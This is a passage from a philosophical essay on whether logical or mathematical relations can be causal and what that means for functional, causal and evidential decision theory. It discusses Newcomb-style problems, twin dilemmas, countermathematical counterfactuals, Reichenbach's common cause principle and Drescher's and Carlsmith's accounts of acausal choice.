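On Price's view, a twin's choice could count as *causally* dependent on the agent's, since nothing the agent does while deliberating breaks the link between their choices. Logical causality would then be ordinary causation in an unusual setting. This appeals to supporters of logical causality, but it depends on defining causation by how an agent should reason. Causal theorists will say that Price has changed the meaning of the word. He expects this objection, and it is hard to answer without already agreeing with him about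 what the agent should do.

### Interventions without agents

James Woodward (*Making Things Happen*, 2003) thinks Menzies and Price made causation too subjective. His view, interventionism, also connects causes with changing things, but doesn't require a person to change them. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention is any process that sets *X* without affecting *Y* by another route. If a passing star stopped the Earth's revolution around the sun, the usual cycle of seasons would end, and this is true whether or not anyone could move a star.

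Scientists use this test, and a commenter gave an example from biology in the 2012 discussion where a reader called TDT's use of graphs trivial. Researchers inferred a network of signaling proteins from data, then used an RNA molecule to change the level of one protein. The protein after it in the network changed, but the one before it did not. The commenter argued that a model built from correlations alone is only statistical, and becomes causal only when it also predicts the results of such an experiment.

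Woodward acknowledges that interventionism doesn't explain causation in non-causal terms, because setting one thing without affecting another by a different route is already a causal idea. Heitmann notes a related difficulty in asking what would happen if everyone took the drug. We may already have to know the surrounding causes to specify which imaginary situations are relevant.

FDT's supporters face a similar circle, since they need to know what depends on the agent's function before they can work out what would follow from a different output. But interventionists can test many of the causal claims in their circle by experiment. Someone who is unsure whether the drug lowers blood pressure can assign it at random and measure the results, whereas no experiment can vary the value of 123 × 456.

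### A world made of cells

Interventions may themselves be dispensable. In the comments on *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*, the 2012 reader who had expected arrows between computations asked Yudkowsky why causality should be a basic part of reasoning. He thought it might just be an efficient way to summarize certain probabilities. His example was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state in steps, each according to the states of its neighbors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* describes how such simple local rules can produce very complex behavior.

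The reader imagined that physicists in 2100 discover that our universe is a cellular automaton, and build instruments that can set individual cells. A reasoner with unlimited computing power wants to predict what will happen in some region of the grid. She starts by treating every possible history of the region as equally likely, then discards those that break the update rule or don't fit what she knows about the region's boundary, including any cells the instruments have set from outside. She never uses the *do* operator, and the reader couldn't see any correct conclusion she would miss without it.

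A small grid shows why he may be right. Suppose each cell in a row holds 0 or 1 and, at each step, copies the cell on its left. A digit that starts in cell A reaches B one step later and C the step after. The cell above B is normally blank, but if an instrument puts a digit there, B copies that digit instead.

| What the reasoner knows | Chance that A held 1 | Chance that C will hold 1 |
|---|---|---|
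| The cell above B is blank, and B holds 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The instrument put a 1 above B | 50% | 100% |

The top row shows what she learns by seeing B, and the bottom row shows what Pearl would calculate by *setting* B. She gets both by ordinary conditioning, because the instrument is part of the grid. The bottom row also rules out the reversed chain C → B → A, because setting B would then have changed A.

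A commenter whose views were close to Pearl's replied that the answer depends on the scale. At the level of individual cells there are no agents, so there are no interventions and, in his view, no causality. On a larger scale, where agents act on their surroundings, interventions become useful, as addition is. The choice between graphs that fit the same probabilities then matters, because only one of them predicts what the agents can achieve. He was content to call causality a useful fiction.

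In 2012, Yudkowsky held that the causal structure of the world was real but that the interventions people imagine on it were not. He agreed that "there is no do() in physics" and that counterfactuals are human constructs, but he thought the usefulness of causality must correspond to something physical and real. This view is less sweeping than his remark about factorizing uncertainty might suggest.

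The reader was right about inference, but his method leads to sensible causal conclusions only because of what the reasoner usually knows. In the table, she has no information about C beyond what she can work out. Suppose someone tells her in advance that C will hold 1. If the cell above B is blank, A must have held 1. If the instrument puts a 1 there, the chance that A held 1 is only 50%. What the instrument does to B is now evidence about A, which came earlier. Her inference is correct, but most people wouldn't conclude that the instrument affects the past.

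This is rather like Satan's information about the coin. People rarely face such cases because they have records of earlier states but not of later ones. Albert and Loewer trace this asymmetry to the universe's low-entropy beginning. So a reasoner in our world could do without interventions and still find that her conclusions had a causal direction, which would not depend on how she prefers to organize her uncertainty.

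### If you had acted differently

Causal decision theorists have another problem if the world is deterministic. The past and the laws of nature then determine what an agent will do, so if she had done anything else, either the past or the laws would have been different.

Lewis's answer was to keep the past almost entirely the same and suppose a small violation of the laws just before the act. Arif Ahmed devised a bet that makes this rule look bad. A physicist is 99% sure that a certain set of deterministic laws is true, and someone will pay her $1 if she correctly says whether it is. She should say yes. The table shows her payoffs under Lewis's rule.

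| How things actually are | If she said yes | If she said no |
|---|---|---|
| The laws hold, and she will say yes | $1 | $1 |
| The laws hold, and she will say no | $0 | $0 |
| The laws don't hold | $0 | $1 |

The top-right entry is the surprising one. Suppose the laws hold and she is going to say yes. If she had said no instead, the laws would have been violated, so "no" would have been the true answer. For the same reason, if she is going to say no, "yes" would have been false. So saying no is never worse than saying yes, and it is better if the laws don't hold. Saying no is worth exactly one cent more, so under Lewis's version of CDT she should deny laws that she is almost certain are true.

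She could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Saying yes is then worth 99 cents and saying no is worth one cent. But causal theorists take both boxes because they think the past would be the same whatever the agent did.

Adam Elga showed that this conflict is very general. Suppose box B contains the million if and only if the state of the universe long ago, under those laws, leads the agent to take one box. If she holds the laws fixed when she supposes that she takes one box, she must also suppose that the million is there. Elga proved that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing the agent performs them can recommend both affirming the laws and taking both boxes in every such case.

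J. Dmitri Gallow responds by accepting two conditionals that can't both be true on the standard theories: if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated, and if she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Both sound right if we hold fixed everything that her choice doesn't cause. But no possible world contains her other choice together with the same laws and initial conditions, so we can't explain why both are true by describing a single way things could have gone.

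Kment considers only possible worlds, so in Ahmed's earlier pair of bets about the past, the $10 that the agent could never win doesn't count in favor of Bet 1. But in a deterministic world, the agent's actual act is the only one compatible with the complete past. The approach therefore also needs a way to evaluate the acts that the past rules out.

Melissa Fusco defends CDT more directly. She treats the laws as a kind of predictor and points out that CDT's advice can depend on how confident an agent is that she will choose a given act. For example, a fugitive who grows sure that she will hide in Damascus has reason to think Death is waiting there, and so to prefer another city. Fusco uses this dependence to avoid one of the assumptions in Elga's proof.

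Albert and Loewer's account holds the laws fixed, so the physicist should say yes. It also holds the large-scale past fixed, so an agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem should take both boxes. But it lets the exact past arrangement of particles vary with the agent's choice, so an agent who bets on that arrangement should take Bet 2, and if the million depended on it, as in Elga's problem, she should take one box. These answers are sensible, but they require a boundary between large-scale and microscopic facts, and it isn't obvious that nature has one. If the boundary only reflects what creatures like us can notice, then what counts as beyond an agent's influence also depends partly on what we can notice.

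CDT still has an advantage over FDT, because a causal theorist can follow Schwarz and avoid supposing anything impossible. But under determinism, she must then suppose that either the laws or the past were different. And when Gallow and Kment decide what to hold fixed, they rely on facts about what the agent's choice causes, much as supporters of FDT rely on facts about which processes depend on the agent's function.

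### Raising one or lowering the other

The contrast between physical and logical causes is therefore weaker than it looked. Anyone who rejects logical causality because it doesn't appear in fundamental physics must also reject the causal link between the flame and the meat. Both kinds of causality also involve awkward hypotheticals, though the logical ones are worse.

Direction gives the parity reading much less support. There is a fact about whether the drug lowers blood pressure or low blood pressure makes people take the drug, and a trial can reveal it. Albert and Loewer can also explain such directions by the universe's low-entropy beginning. Nobody has found a trial that shows two digits come before their xor, or anything like a low-entropy beginning that would explain why they do. A sticking calculator does give evidence of an arrow from a sum to a display, but that evidence comes from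 physical facts about the calculator.

Even if logical and physical causation were completely on a par, that wouldn't show that logical causality is real. Russell's standard is whether a relation appears in the basic laws of physics, and neither kind of causation meets it. Both might meet Price's standard, which is whether a deliberating agent should rely on the relation. An eliminativist and a follower of Price could therefore agree that the million depends on the agent's choice just as the meat depends on the flame, but the eliminativist would mean that neither dependence is real.

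Quoting Russell therefore doesn't help a realist about logical causality, who needs a standard that both physical and logical causality meet. Albert and Loewer give the best reason to think that physical causes have a direction regardless of what anyone believes, but their argument relies on a feature of the early universe that mathematics lacks. The link between twins can meet Price's standard, but only because that standard makes dependence a matter of how an agent should reason, which a deflationist can already accept.

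## What sets physical causes apart if physics is mathematical

Albert and Loewer trace the direction of physical causes to the orderly state of the early universe, and arithmetic has no such starting state. But Yudkowsky asked Drescher, "what is physics except math?", which suggests that the contrast is less sharp. If the universe is a piece of mathematics, then a flame cooking meat is one mathematical fact leading to another, just as a sum leads to the number on a display. It would then be odd to call the physical link real and the logical one merely convenient.

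### Three claims about physics and mathematics

Someone who says that physics is math might mean only that mathematics describes the physical world. This is true, but it doesn't make physical causes mathematical, just as describing trains with numbers in a timetable doesn't make trains numbers. Describing the physical world may not even require numbers. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1980 that physicists could state Newton's theory of gravity without mentioning them, though it would be much less convenient.

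Ontic structural realists make the stronger claim that the world consists of relations, with no underlying things that have a nature of their own. Their best evidence is that physicists often keep a theory's equations after abandoning the theory. For example, Augustin Fresnel derived his equations for reflected light from the idea that light is a vibration in an ether, and physicists kept the equations after they gave up the ether. The usual objection is that relations need something to relate, just as there can't be siblings without people. James Ladyman and Don Ross, who defend structural realism, refuse to say what makes a structure physical rather than mathematical.

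Structural realism, the view that the physical world consists of relations, would help the case for logical causality a little, because nobody could then object that sums lack the material substance needed to affect a calculator. But it doesn't follow that the relation between a sum and a calculator's display is causal.

The physicist Max Tegmark takes the strongest position, that the universe is a mathematical object and every other mathematical object exists in the same way. Yudkowsky's question shows that logical causes are as real as physical ones only if something like this is true. The main objection is that the claim predicts too little. Some mathematical objects match our universe exactly up to today and then fall into chaos, and Tegmark needs a reason to expect that we don't live in one of them.

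Physical and logical causes would still differ even if Tegmark were right that every mathematical object exists. One of those objects would contain a cook very like ours who turned his flame down and served the meat rare. When we say what would have happened with a lower flame, we could be talking about him. Some objects would also contain operations other than multiplication that turn 123 and 456 into a different number, but none would contain a different answer to 123 × 456.

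The parity reading doesn't depend on any of the three claims if it is also deflationary. Someone who thinks every causal model is just a way of organizing uncertainty doesn't need a view about what the universe consists of.

### Specifying the world in a few bits

Drescher replied to Yudkowsky that physical laws and initial conditions together compactly specify all of space-time. For example, a cellular automaton might have 100 cells in a ring, each holding 0 or 1, with each cell's next state depending on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so the rule needs eight bits, one for each pattern. The first row, which is the ring's initial state, needs another 100. These 108 bits determine all 100,000 cells in the first 1,000 rows.

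Suppose the first row contains two identical patches, each 41 cells wide, that don't overlap. Because influence travels only one cell per row, the middle cells of the two patches will match for the next 20 rows, even though no cell has influenced both. This is a small version of the twin dilemma. Anyone who has the 108 bits can work out that the middle cells match, so she would learn nothing new from an added statement about the link between them.

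Drescher is therefore right that physical laws do something logical links don't. But someone who knew the laws and initial conditions of a universe containing a grill would also learn nothing new from being told that a flame cooked some meat. If a link were unreal because it added nothing to the description, most ordinary causes would be unreal too.

The test also assigns zero bits to any logical link, whether or not the link is real. Specifying the automaton's rule takes eight bits because there are 256 rules it might have been, while a truth of arithmetic takes none because there are no alternatives to exclude. So a zero here shows only that the link between the patches is derivative, meaning that the rule, the first row and mathematics together settle it. Whether the 500th row holds an even number of 1s is also derivative, and nobody would call that unreal.

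The link can save work, because someone who fills in the grid by hand and notices that the patches match can copy some of the cells instead of calculating them. This makes it useful to a person with limited time, as a deflationist would expect.

Drescher's reply has a further gap, because compactness alone doesn't determine which way causes run. Suppose the rule makes a cell 1 exactly when an odd number of the three cells above it hold 1. On a ring of 100 cells, each row has only one possible predecessor. The rule and the *last* row therefore also determine the whole grid from 108 bits, so the length of the description doesn't make the first row the cause, an objection Russell also raised about the planets.

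*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a post on Less Wrong, offers a way to fill the gap. Like Albert and Loewer's account, it relies on the universe's orderly beginning, and it points out that hardly any of the possible end states lead back to an orderly beginning. The automaton illustrates this too. If the first row holds a single 1, seven bits are enough to specify its cell, so the whole grid takes about 15. A typical later row is a jumble that takes dozens of bits to write out unless it is described as whatever follows from the first row, so the short description of the grid starts with the first row.

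The post's author concludes that causality is real but that people made up counterfactuals. A commenter replied that the orderly beginning itself needs explaining, which is fair but doesn't help logical causality. Combined with the orderly beginning, Drescher's point separates physical causes from logical links, because arithmetic has no orderly first row from which the rest follows step by step.

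### A causal universe or a merely logical one

By 2012, Yudkowsky's view was more complicated than his question to Drescher suggests. He counted causal relations as one kind of logical relation, but added that "we still live in a causal universe", not a "merely logical" one. He treated causality as basic in his model of the world and said he had not yet reduced it to anything else.

A universe with only logical relations would be something like a completed sudoku. Every digit limits what the others can be, but no square comes first, and no rule produces each row from the one above. The cells of a cellular automaton are also logically related, but each row determines the next. Yudkowsky asked why everything in the known universe resembles the automaton. The universe could have contained Time-Turners, the time-travel devices in the Harry Potter books, and then its history would have had to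 be consistent as a whole, like the sudoku.

Wei Dai asked why a decision theory that can already handle logical relations in general should single out causal ones, if they are only a special case. He noted that nobody builds the three dimensions of space into a theory of rational choice. He wanted a theory that would work with or without time-travel devices such as Time-Turners. He also couldn't see how causality could be both basic and a kind of logic, because the laws of physics, taken as logical relations, have no direction.

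Dai seems right that a general theory shouldn't assume a causal universe. An agent can learn by observation that earlier states settle later ones, just as she can learn how many dimensions space has. But this doesn't make logical links causal. If causal relations are logical relations with a step-by-step order, other logical relations may lack that order, just as a rectangle may lack a square's equal sides. A realist about logical causality would still have to show that the order holds between a sum and a display.

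### Whether arithmetic explains why the calculators agree

Perhaps arithmetic explains the agreement between the calculators on Mars and Venus without causing it. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, defends explanations of this kind. In his best-known example, a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by three. Lange thinks such explanations work because the mathematical facts are necessary in a stronger sense than the laws of nature. The laws of motion could have been different, but no change to them would have let the mother share the whole strawberries equally.

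Mathematics can also explain what many separate histories have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* describes gaps in the asteroid belt, which lie where orbits are unstable. Each missing asteroid left by its own route, but an analysis of the orbits shows why almost any asteroid that started there would have left.

The calculator case looks similar. Suppose the calculator on Mars is electronic and the one on Venus runs on gears. An engineer could explain each display by following the electrons in one machine and the gears in the other, but their agreement would look like luck until she added that both machines multiply and that 123 × 456 is 56,088.

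Some philosophers object that ordinary physical facts explain cases like these. They say the mother fails because she has 23 strawberries and not 24, and the calculators agree because people built them to multiply. Both facts matter, but the engineer can't tell from how the machines work that they will show 56,088 until somebody does the multiplication. She can also still give her explanation when she already knows the product, so it doesn't depend on her being uncertain, and this supports the realist.

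### Changing the arithmetic

FDT needs more than an explanation. It needs to know what would have happened if a computation had come out differently. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, try to answer questions of this kind. They use an example that Alan Baker introduced in *Are There Genuine Mathematical Explanations Of Physical Phenomena?*

Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17. Suppose their surroundings limit them to cycles of 12 to 18 years, and their predators have cycles of two or three years. The table shows how many years after emerging together a cicada and a predator will do so again.

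| Cicada's cycle | Years until it meets the 2-year predator | Years until it meets the 3-year predator |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 12 | 12 |
| 13 years | 26 | 39 |
| 14 years | 14 | 42 |
| 15 years | 30 | 15 |
| 16 years | 16 | 48 |
| 17 years | 34 | 51 |
| 18 years | 18 | 18 |

Only the cicadas with 13-year and 17-year cycles avoid meeting one of the predators every time they emerge, because 13 and 17 are prime.

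Baron and colleagues ask what would have happened if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6. They change multiplication so that 2 × 6 is 13, and keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as they can without contradiction. They also keep the match between numbers and the years of a cicada's life. A period of 13 years would then divide into six two-year periods, so a 13-year cicada would meet predators with a two-year cycle every time it emerged, and cicadas wouldn't have evolved that cycle. Giving 13 the factors 19 and 23 would have made no difference, because the cicadas have no predators with such long cycles.

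They then draw a graph that includes the mathematics. Arrows run from the facts that 13 and 17 are prime to the fact that neither number shares a factor with 2 or 3, and from there to the cicadas' cycles. Setting the middle fact cuts the arrows from the facts about primes. The Less Wrong reader of 2012 had expected to find this in TDT. The equations work the same way whether someone removes a predator or changes the arithmetic.

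But Baron and colleagues assume their conditionals are true rather than arguing for them, and then work out what one has to hold fixed to make them true. They have to break most of the links between numbers and the physical world, because a change in arithmetic that affected the law of gravity might leave no galaxies, and so no cicadas. If several ways to keep arithmetic consistent are equally good, they choose between them according to the reasoner's interests.

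What the calculators would have shown if 123 × 456 had been 56,089 depends on what one holds fixed. If one holds fixed that they multiply correctly, both would have shown 56,089. If one holds fixed how their circuits respond to each key, both would have shown 56,088 and been wrong. FDT's supporters need the displays to change, so they must hold the correctness fixed and let the circuits vary, but arithmetic doesn't determine that choice.

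A realist might reply that the circuits obey arithmetic too, so changing the product should change what they do. But it is hard to change one product without changing other arithmetic, as Kasirzadeh (2021) shows for the cicada case in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*. If 2 × 6 is 13 and 2 × 3 is still 6, then 2 × 2 × 3 is 13. But if 2 × 2 is still 4 and 4 × 3 is still 12, then 2 × 2 × 3 is also 12, so 12 would equal 13.

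This is a little too quick, because it assumes that we can still group the numbers in a product however we like. Baron and colleagues could drop that rule, and their multiplication table would then be consistent, because any table with one answer for each pair of numbers is. But they would have changed much more than the factors of 13. For example, 2 × 2 × 3 would no longer have a single value. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* makes the related objection that, after such a change, the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers.

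Kasirzadeh also points out that 13 could fail to be prime by having 1 as its *only* factor, which wouldn't harm a 13-year cicada. So whether cicadas would have kept their cycle if 13 hadn't been prime depends on how we imagine 13 not being prime. Imagining this also has no practical use. Imagining that Suzy didn't throw a rock shows us how to save a window, but we can't protect cicadas by changing whether 13 is prime.

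Kasirzadeh prefers a view close to Lange's, on which the fact that 13 is prime explains the cicadas' cycle by showing that, in their circumstances, the best cycle had to be a prime number. This is awkward for a realist about logical causality. If an explanation works because the mathematics could not have been different, we can't use it to work out what a twin would have done if the mathematics had been different. Baron and colleagues offer a way to work this out, but the answer depends on what the reasoner chooses to hold fixed.

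### Grounding as a kind of causation

Philosophers say that one fact *grounds* another when the second holds in virtue of the first. The set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, not the other way round. Jonathan Schaffer proposed in 2016 modelling grounding with the kind of equations that Pearl's followers use for causes. In 2018, Alastair Wilson argued that the two relations are alike because grounding *is* a kind of causation. Without Socrates, the set wouldn't have existed, just as the meat wouldn't have cooked without the flame.

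If Wilson is right, causation needn't be physical, and grounding can also help a realist explain its direction. Most philosophers who believe in grounding would say that "exactly one of the two digits is odd" holds because of facts about each digit, however likely those facts seemed beforehand. Someone could object that this order only reflects how we built the sentence, and that we could equally well build the other digit from the digit of pi and the xor. But we can define a digit of the square root of 2 without mentioning pi, while the xor refers to both numbers. This seems a better reason to put the digits first than anything in the mathematician's probabilities, although mathematicians can often define the same thing in several ways.

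Grounding is harder to find between the mathematics and a machine. A calculator displays a particular number in virtue of which segments are lit, and the segments are lit because of what happened in the circuits. The product of 123 and 456 doesn't seem to ground either fact. FDT needs an arrow from the function to the brains, but if there is grounding here at all, it may run the other way. Just as the set exists because of its member, one might think that a way of reasoning leads to cooperation because of what happens in the brains that reason that way.

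A Platonist, who thinks that mathematical objects exist independently of the physical world, will deny that sums depend on calculators. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that calculators depend on sums. Wilson's comparison with ordinary causes also relies on what would have happened if the ground had been absent, which is another impossible supposition when the ground is a sum.

### Correlations that have no common cause

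Yudkowsky's argument for the logical node relied on the rule that an unexplained correlation points to a missing arrow or common cause. Hans Reichenbach stated a version of this rule in a 1956 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* illustrates it with two geysers a mile apart that nearly always erupt together. Most people would suspect a common source underground.

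But the rule has exceptions. Suppose a particle splits in two and chance determines how the parts fly off, while their total momentum stays the same. The momentum of each part then fixes that of the other, even though nothing earlier settled either of them. In electromagnetism, the total charge in a region fixes the electric flux through any surface around it. This would hold even at the first moment of the universe, when there could be no earlier common cause. So a law can link two things without a third thing that produces both.

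Elliott Sober's exception is closer to the case of the calculators. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for centuries, so they correlate. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* quotes Sober's explanation that each has risen for "endogenous", or internal, reasons. The encyclopedia suggests a way to rescue the rule. If we already know this year's price and sea level, knowing next year's price doesn't help us predict next year's sea level. The correlation appears only when we look at the whole record at once.

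We can treat the calculators the same way. If the astronomer knows the state of both machines at one moment, she can work out the next step of each in her head. She is unsure what they will display only because there are too many steps for her to follow. She doesn't need a logical node at any step, and two machines that start in the same state and take the same steps will end in the same state. If a realist asks why the steps lead to 56,088, the answer is the long multiplication itself, carried out once on each planet.

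The encyclopedia's newer entry, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), raises a different problem. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, hitting the smaller region correlates with hitting the larger one only because a dart in the smaller region is also in the larger one. Lewis therefore required causes and effects to be distinct events, which excludes cases where one logically entails the other. The entry suggests Reichenbach's rule needs the same restriction.

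This is a serious problem for the logical node. Given how the Mars calculator works and the state it starts in, the result of the calculation entails what the display will show. Causal modellers usually exclude mathematically or conceptually linked variables for the same reason. The restricted rule doesn't cover links of this kind, so a realist can't simply use it to infer a logical cause. The realist's best hope is that nobody has defined "distinct" very well. For example, two regions of a dartboard that almost coincide will also correlate, even though neither contains the other.

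The product screens off one display from the other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that not everything that screens off a correlation is a common cause. In an example from the older entry, Cleopatra puts one molecule of a deadly poison into each of a hundred goblets of wine and has a hundred slaves drink half a goblet each. If a slave swallows the molecule, both hands turn red, and then the slave dies. Once we know whether a slave died, we learn nothing more about the right hand by seeing the left. But the death comes after the redness, so it can't have caused the redness.

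## Whether a choice needs causes, and where the answer changes the decision

Even if no logical node causes what the twins do, an agent may have good reason to cooperate for the sake of her twin's cooperation. Drescher argued in *Good and Real* that an act can be a means to an end it doesn't cause, so people sometimes have a choice about things they can't influence.

### A raised hand and the distant past

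Drescher (2009) gives a short version of the argument in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagines a virtual world in which a computer program determines everything that happens. A creature there has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It works out what would happen if it went each way, then goes to the fruit. Drescher calls this a choice, even though the program had already settled the outcome, because choosing is a kind of calculation. Adding up a list of numbers also has a predetermined result, and nobody denies that the adding takes place.

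Next he defines a property P. The universe has P at a given moment if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. Suppose physics is deterministic and he would like the universe to have had P a billion years ago. He only has to raise his hand. This doesn't change the past, and in the ordinary sense it doesn't cause anything in the past either. But he can't raise his hand and reasonably expect the past to have lacked P. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. (Ahmed's pair of bets concerns a proposition of this kind, and an agent who agrees with Drescher takes Bet 2 and wins her dollar.)

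In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent's surroundings and simulates what follows. Leading to her taking one box is a property the snapshot may have, like P, and the predictor fills box B if the snapshot has it. So she can take one box for the sake of the million.

A causal theorist should resist this last step. Saying that the universe once had P is arguably a roundabout way of saying that a hand is up now, but it's harder to say the same of the statement that a box contains a pile of banknotes. Drescher needs the further claim that if the box is full exactly when the snapshot has the property, then a choice about one is a choice about the other. Claims like this can fail. If someone crosses the street only when it is clear, the street is always clear when she crosses, but she can't clear it by choosing to cross.

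Her crossings match clear streets only because she looks first, so they might not match if she crossed on a whim. But raising a hand on a whim doesn't break the link with P, because the laws cover whims too, as would an accurate simulation. So Drescher can point to a link that holds however she comes to choose and doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

One reader of the book couldn't see how a relation so much like causation could be more than correlation without being causation. The best answer is that the link is an implication, which is stronger than a correlation but has no direction. With a perfect predictor, a full box implies that she takes one box just as much as the reverse. Her act is the means and the million is the end only because she is deciding about the act. This resembles Price's view, on which dependence reflects how a deliberating agent should reason.

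The talk ends with a prisoner's dilemma that has no predictor. Each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Both players are good enough at such problems to find the right answer, and both know this. If one of them concludes that cooperating is right, she can expect the other to conclude the same, much as you can predict someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself. So Drescher thinks both should cooperate.

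This case is weaker than the raised hand. If defecting is the right answer, a correct solver cannot cooperate, and supposing that one did is like supposing that a sum had a different total. Drescher therefore needs an account of such suppositions as well. He said he had no precise theory of what "would" happen "if", and he left open how far the argument extends to people who reason imperfectly.

Drescher described the theory in his book as a modified form of evidentialism. It differs from ordinary EDT when both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, since she no longer needs evidence that it is there. Drescher says she should take only the large box, because if she took both, the large box would have been empty. Schwarz thinks taking both is the rational choice, since it guarantees her an extra $1,000, though he grants that nearly everyone who takes one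 box leaves with a million.

In Drescher's account, the agent only has to know what her act implies. Unlike TDT, the account adds no node for the output of a computation and cuts no arrows. This makes it simpler than TDT, but leaves the agent without a rule for rejecting bad inferences such as the one about the street. Drescher hoped that Yudkowsky's work would lead to a more rigorous theory.

### Conditioning on the output

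Wei Dai kept the idea of choosing an algorithm's output but dropped the surgery. To evaluate a strategy, his agent temporarily adds an axiom saying that its algorithm is equivalent to that strategy, then recalculates its logical uncertainties and works out its expected payoff. FDT uses E(*V* | do(*F* = *a*)), while Dai's approach amounts to E(*V* | *F* = *a*), except that his agent evaluates a whole plan of responses instead of one action.

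Dai told Yudkowsky that their theories seemed to be two versions of the same one, his own evidential and Yudkowsky's causal. He thought his looked simpler and asked what advantage the causal version had. One reply was that causal reasoning can show when a correlation runs the wrong way, as in the street example. Another contributor suggested that the difference might disappear, because a TDT agent has already accounted for everything that goes into her decision. It does disappear in the simplest graphs, because no arrows lead into *F*.

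Yudkowsky and Dai treat Drescher's example of the actions worth 6 and 7 differently. Yudkowsky used surgery to keep the agent from overrating A6, but Dai wanted his agent to assume that A6 was the better action while predicting what would follow from choosing it. If a very similar agent is about to face the same decision, that assumption lets the first agent correctly predict that the other will choose A6 too. The first agent discards the assumption after making the prediction.

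This preserves a useful inference, but the agent has to be careful about which conclusions she keeps after dropping the supposition. A prediction about the other agent tells her something relevant, but if she keeps "A6 is worth at least 7", she has made the original mistake.

### Whether to call it control

Drescher avoided the word "control" for links that aren't causal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends using it for them. He imagines two copies of a deterministic AI system in identical simulated rooms, far apart, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one copy writes on its board also appears on the other's. If somebody offered one copy $10 million to make the boards differ, it would fail. Carlsmith calls this "acausal control".

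Carlsmith distinguishes controlling the past from changing it. Suppose the copying happens on Monday and the system makes a choice on Friday. What Monday's program would do with Friday's inputs was settled on Monday. But if the system later finds an untouched archive copy of that program and runs it with the same inputs, it will see the program make the same choice it made on Friday. Carlsmith thinks the system could decide on Friday what would always have been true of the archive copy, even though nothing in the archive changed.

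Carlsmith's argument against CDT is about expected values. Each copy can either send the other $1 million or keep $1,000. Suppose one of them is 99% sure that the other will keep the $1,000. Under CDT, sending is worth 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, and keeping is worth $1,000 more, or $11,000. But if it sends the money, the other copy will too, so it shouldn't *expect* to get $10,000. He finds it silly to choose by comparing amounts one shouldn't expect to receive. This is a good objection to CDT, but EDT avoids the problem without appealing to control.

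The idea is older than these debates. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with two halves, in which his double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and said it isn't true causation, though he thought it just as good for getting things done.

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought it was misleading to say "control" when he meant "correlated". One compared the copies to two atoms that start with the same position and velocity in separate rooms. The atoms will move in the same way, but neither controls the other. Carlsmith says that each copy is equally the other's puppet. Ordinary control is rarely mutual in this way, since a car doesn't steer its driver.

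Another reader proposed that the algorithm controls both copies. This restores a one-way direction, but only by bringing back the logical node and the question of what that node does. It is simpler to say, as Drescher does, that each copy can treat the other's action as settled by its own decision when it asks what to do.

The control is also narrower than the whiteboard example suggests. *Notes on can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith, points out that cooperation needs only a shared decision algorithm, not a whole shared mind. It is easier to find someone who would make the same choice in a simple dilemma than someone who would draw the same picture on a whiteboard.

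### Keeping a commitment

A 2026 proposal called "commitment theory" is meant to reach FDT's advice without unusual relations or impossible worlds. It recommends making one very general commitment now, which is to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts well threatens only people he expects to pay. He won't threaten someone he knows is committed to refusing. On this reading, FDT and its relatives describe which commitments are worth making rather than which choices are rational, and keeping a worthwhile commitment may later be irrational.

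This makes some of FDT's strangest advice easier to understand. In a modified version of a case from MacAskill, an agent must open one of two transparent boxes. Opening the right-hand box will cover her home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb. A long-dead predictor would have put the bomb there only if he expected her to choose the right-hand box, and he is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT tells her to open the left-hand box, even though she can see the bomb.

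Many philosophers take this as a refutation. But in advance, committing to the right box almost certainly means hours of cleaning, while committing to the left box means a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. Committing to the left box is better unless burning to death is at least 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. An agent who made that commitment and then sees the bomb has been extraordinarily unlucky. This doesn't show that any person could keep such a commitment.

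A causal theorist can accept nearly all of this, just as she can accept an early contract to take one box. Schwarz thinks an agent who commits herself makes her later self carry out the plan like an automaton, so she no longer decides anything when the time comes. He disagrees with FDT about what she should do if she still has a decision to make.

Commitment theory also leaves open the main question of what depends on an agent's options, though it explains when she should evaluate them. A CDT agent who already has a copy still has no causal reason to commit to cooperating. The proposal's author replies that hardly anyone has been predicted in enough detail before committing for this to matter, which is probably true of people but doesn't help in the exact-twin case. The author also grants that an agent still needs the right counterfactuals to know what to commit to when she faces someone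 similar but not identical.

### Copies that agree

In the exact-twin dilemma, only the CDT agent defects. An EDT agent, a follower of Drescher and an FDT agent could disagree about whether the twins' shared function causes anything, but each would still cooperate and leave with $1,000,000. So a person can have good reason to cooperate with her twin without having any reason to believe in logical causality.

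*Operationalizing FDT* describes another case of this kind. Somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button, which costs $1. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000. All three copies will do the same thing, so pressing earns $997 and not pressing earns nothing.

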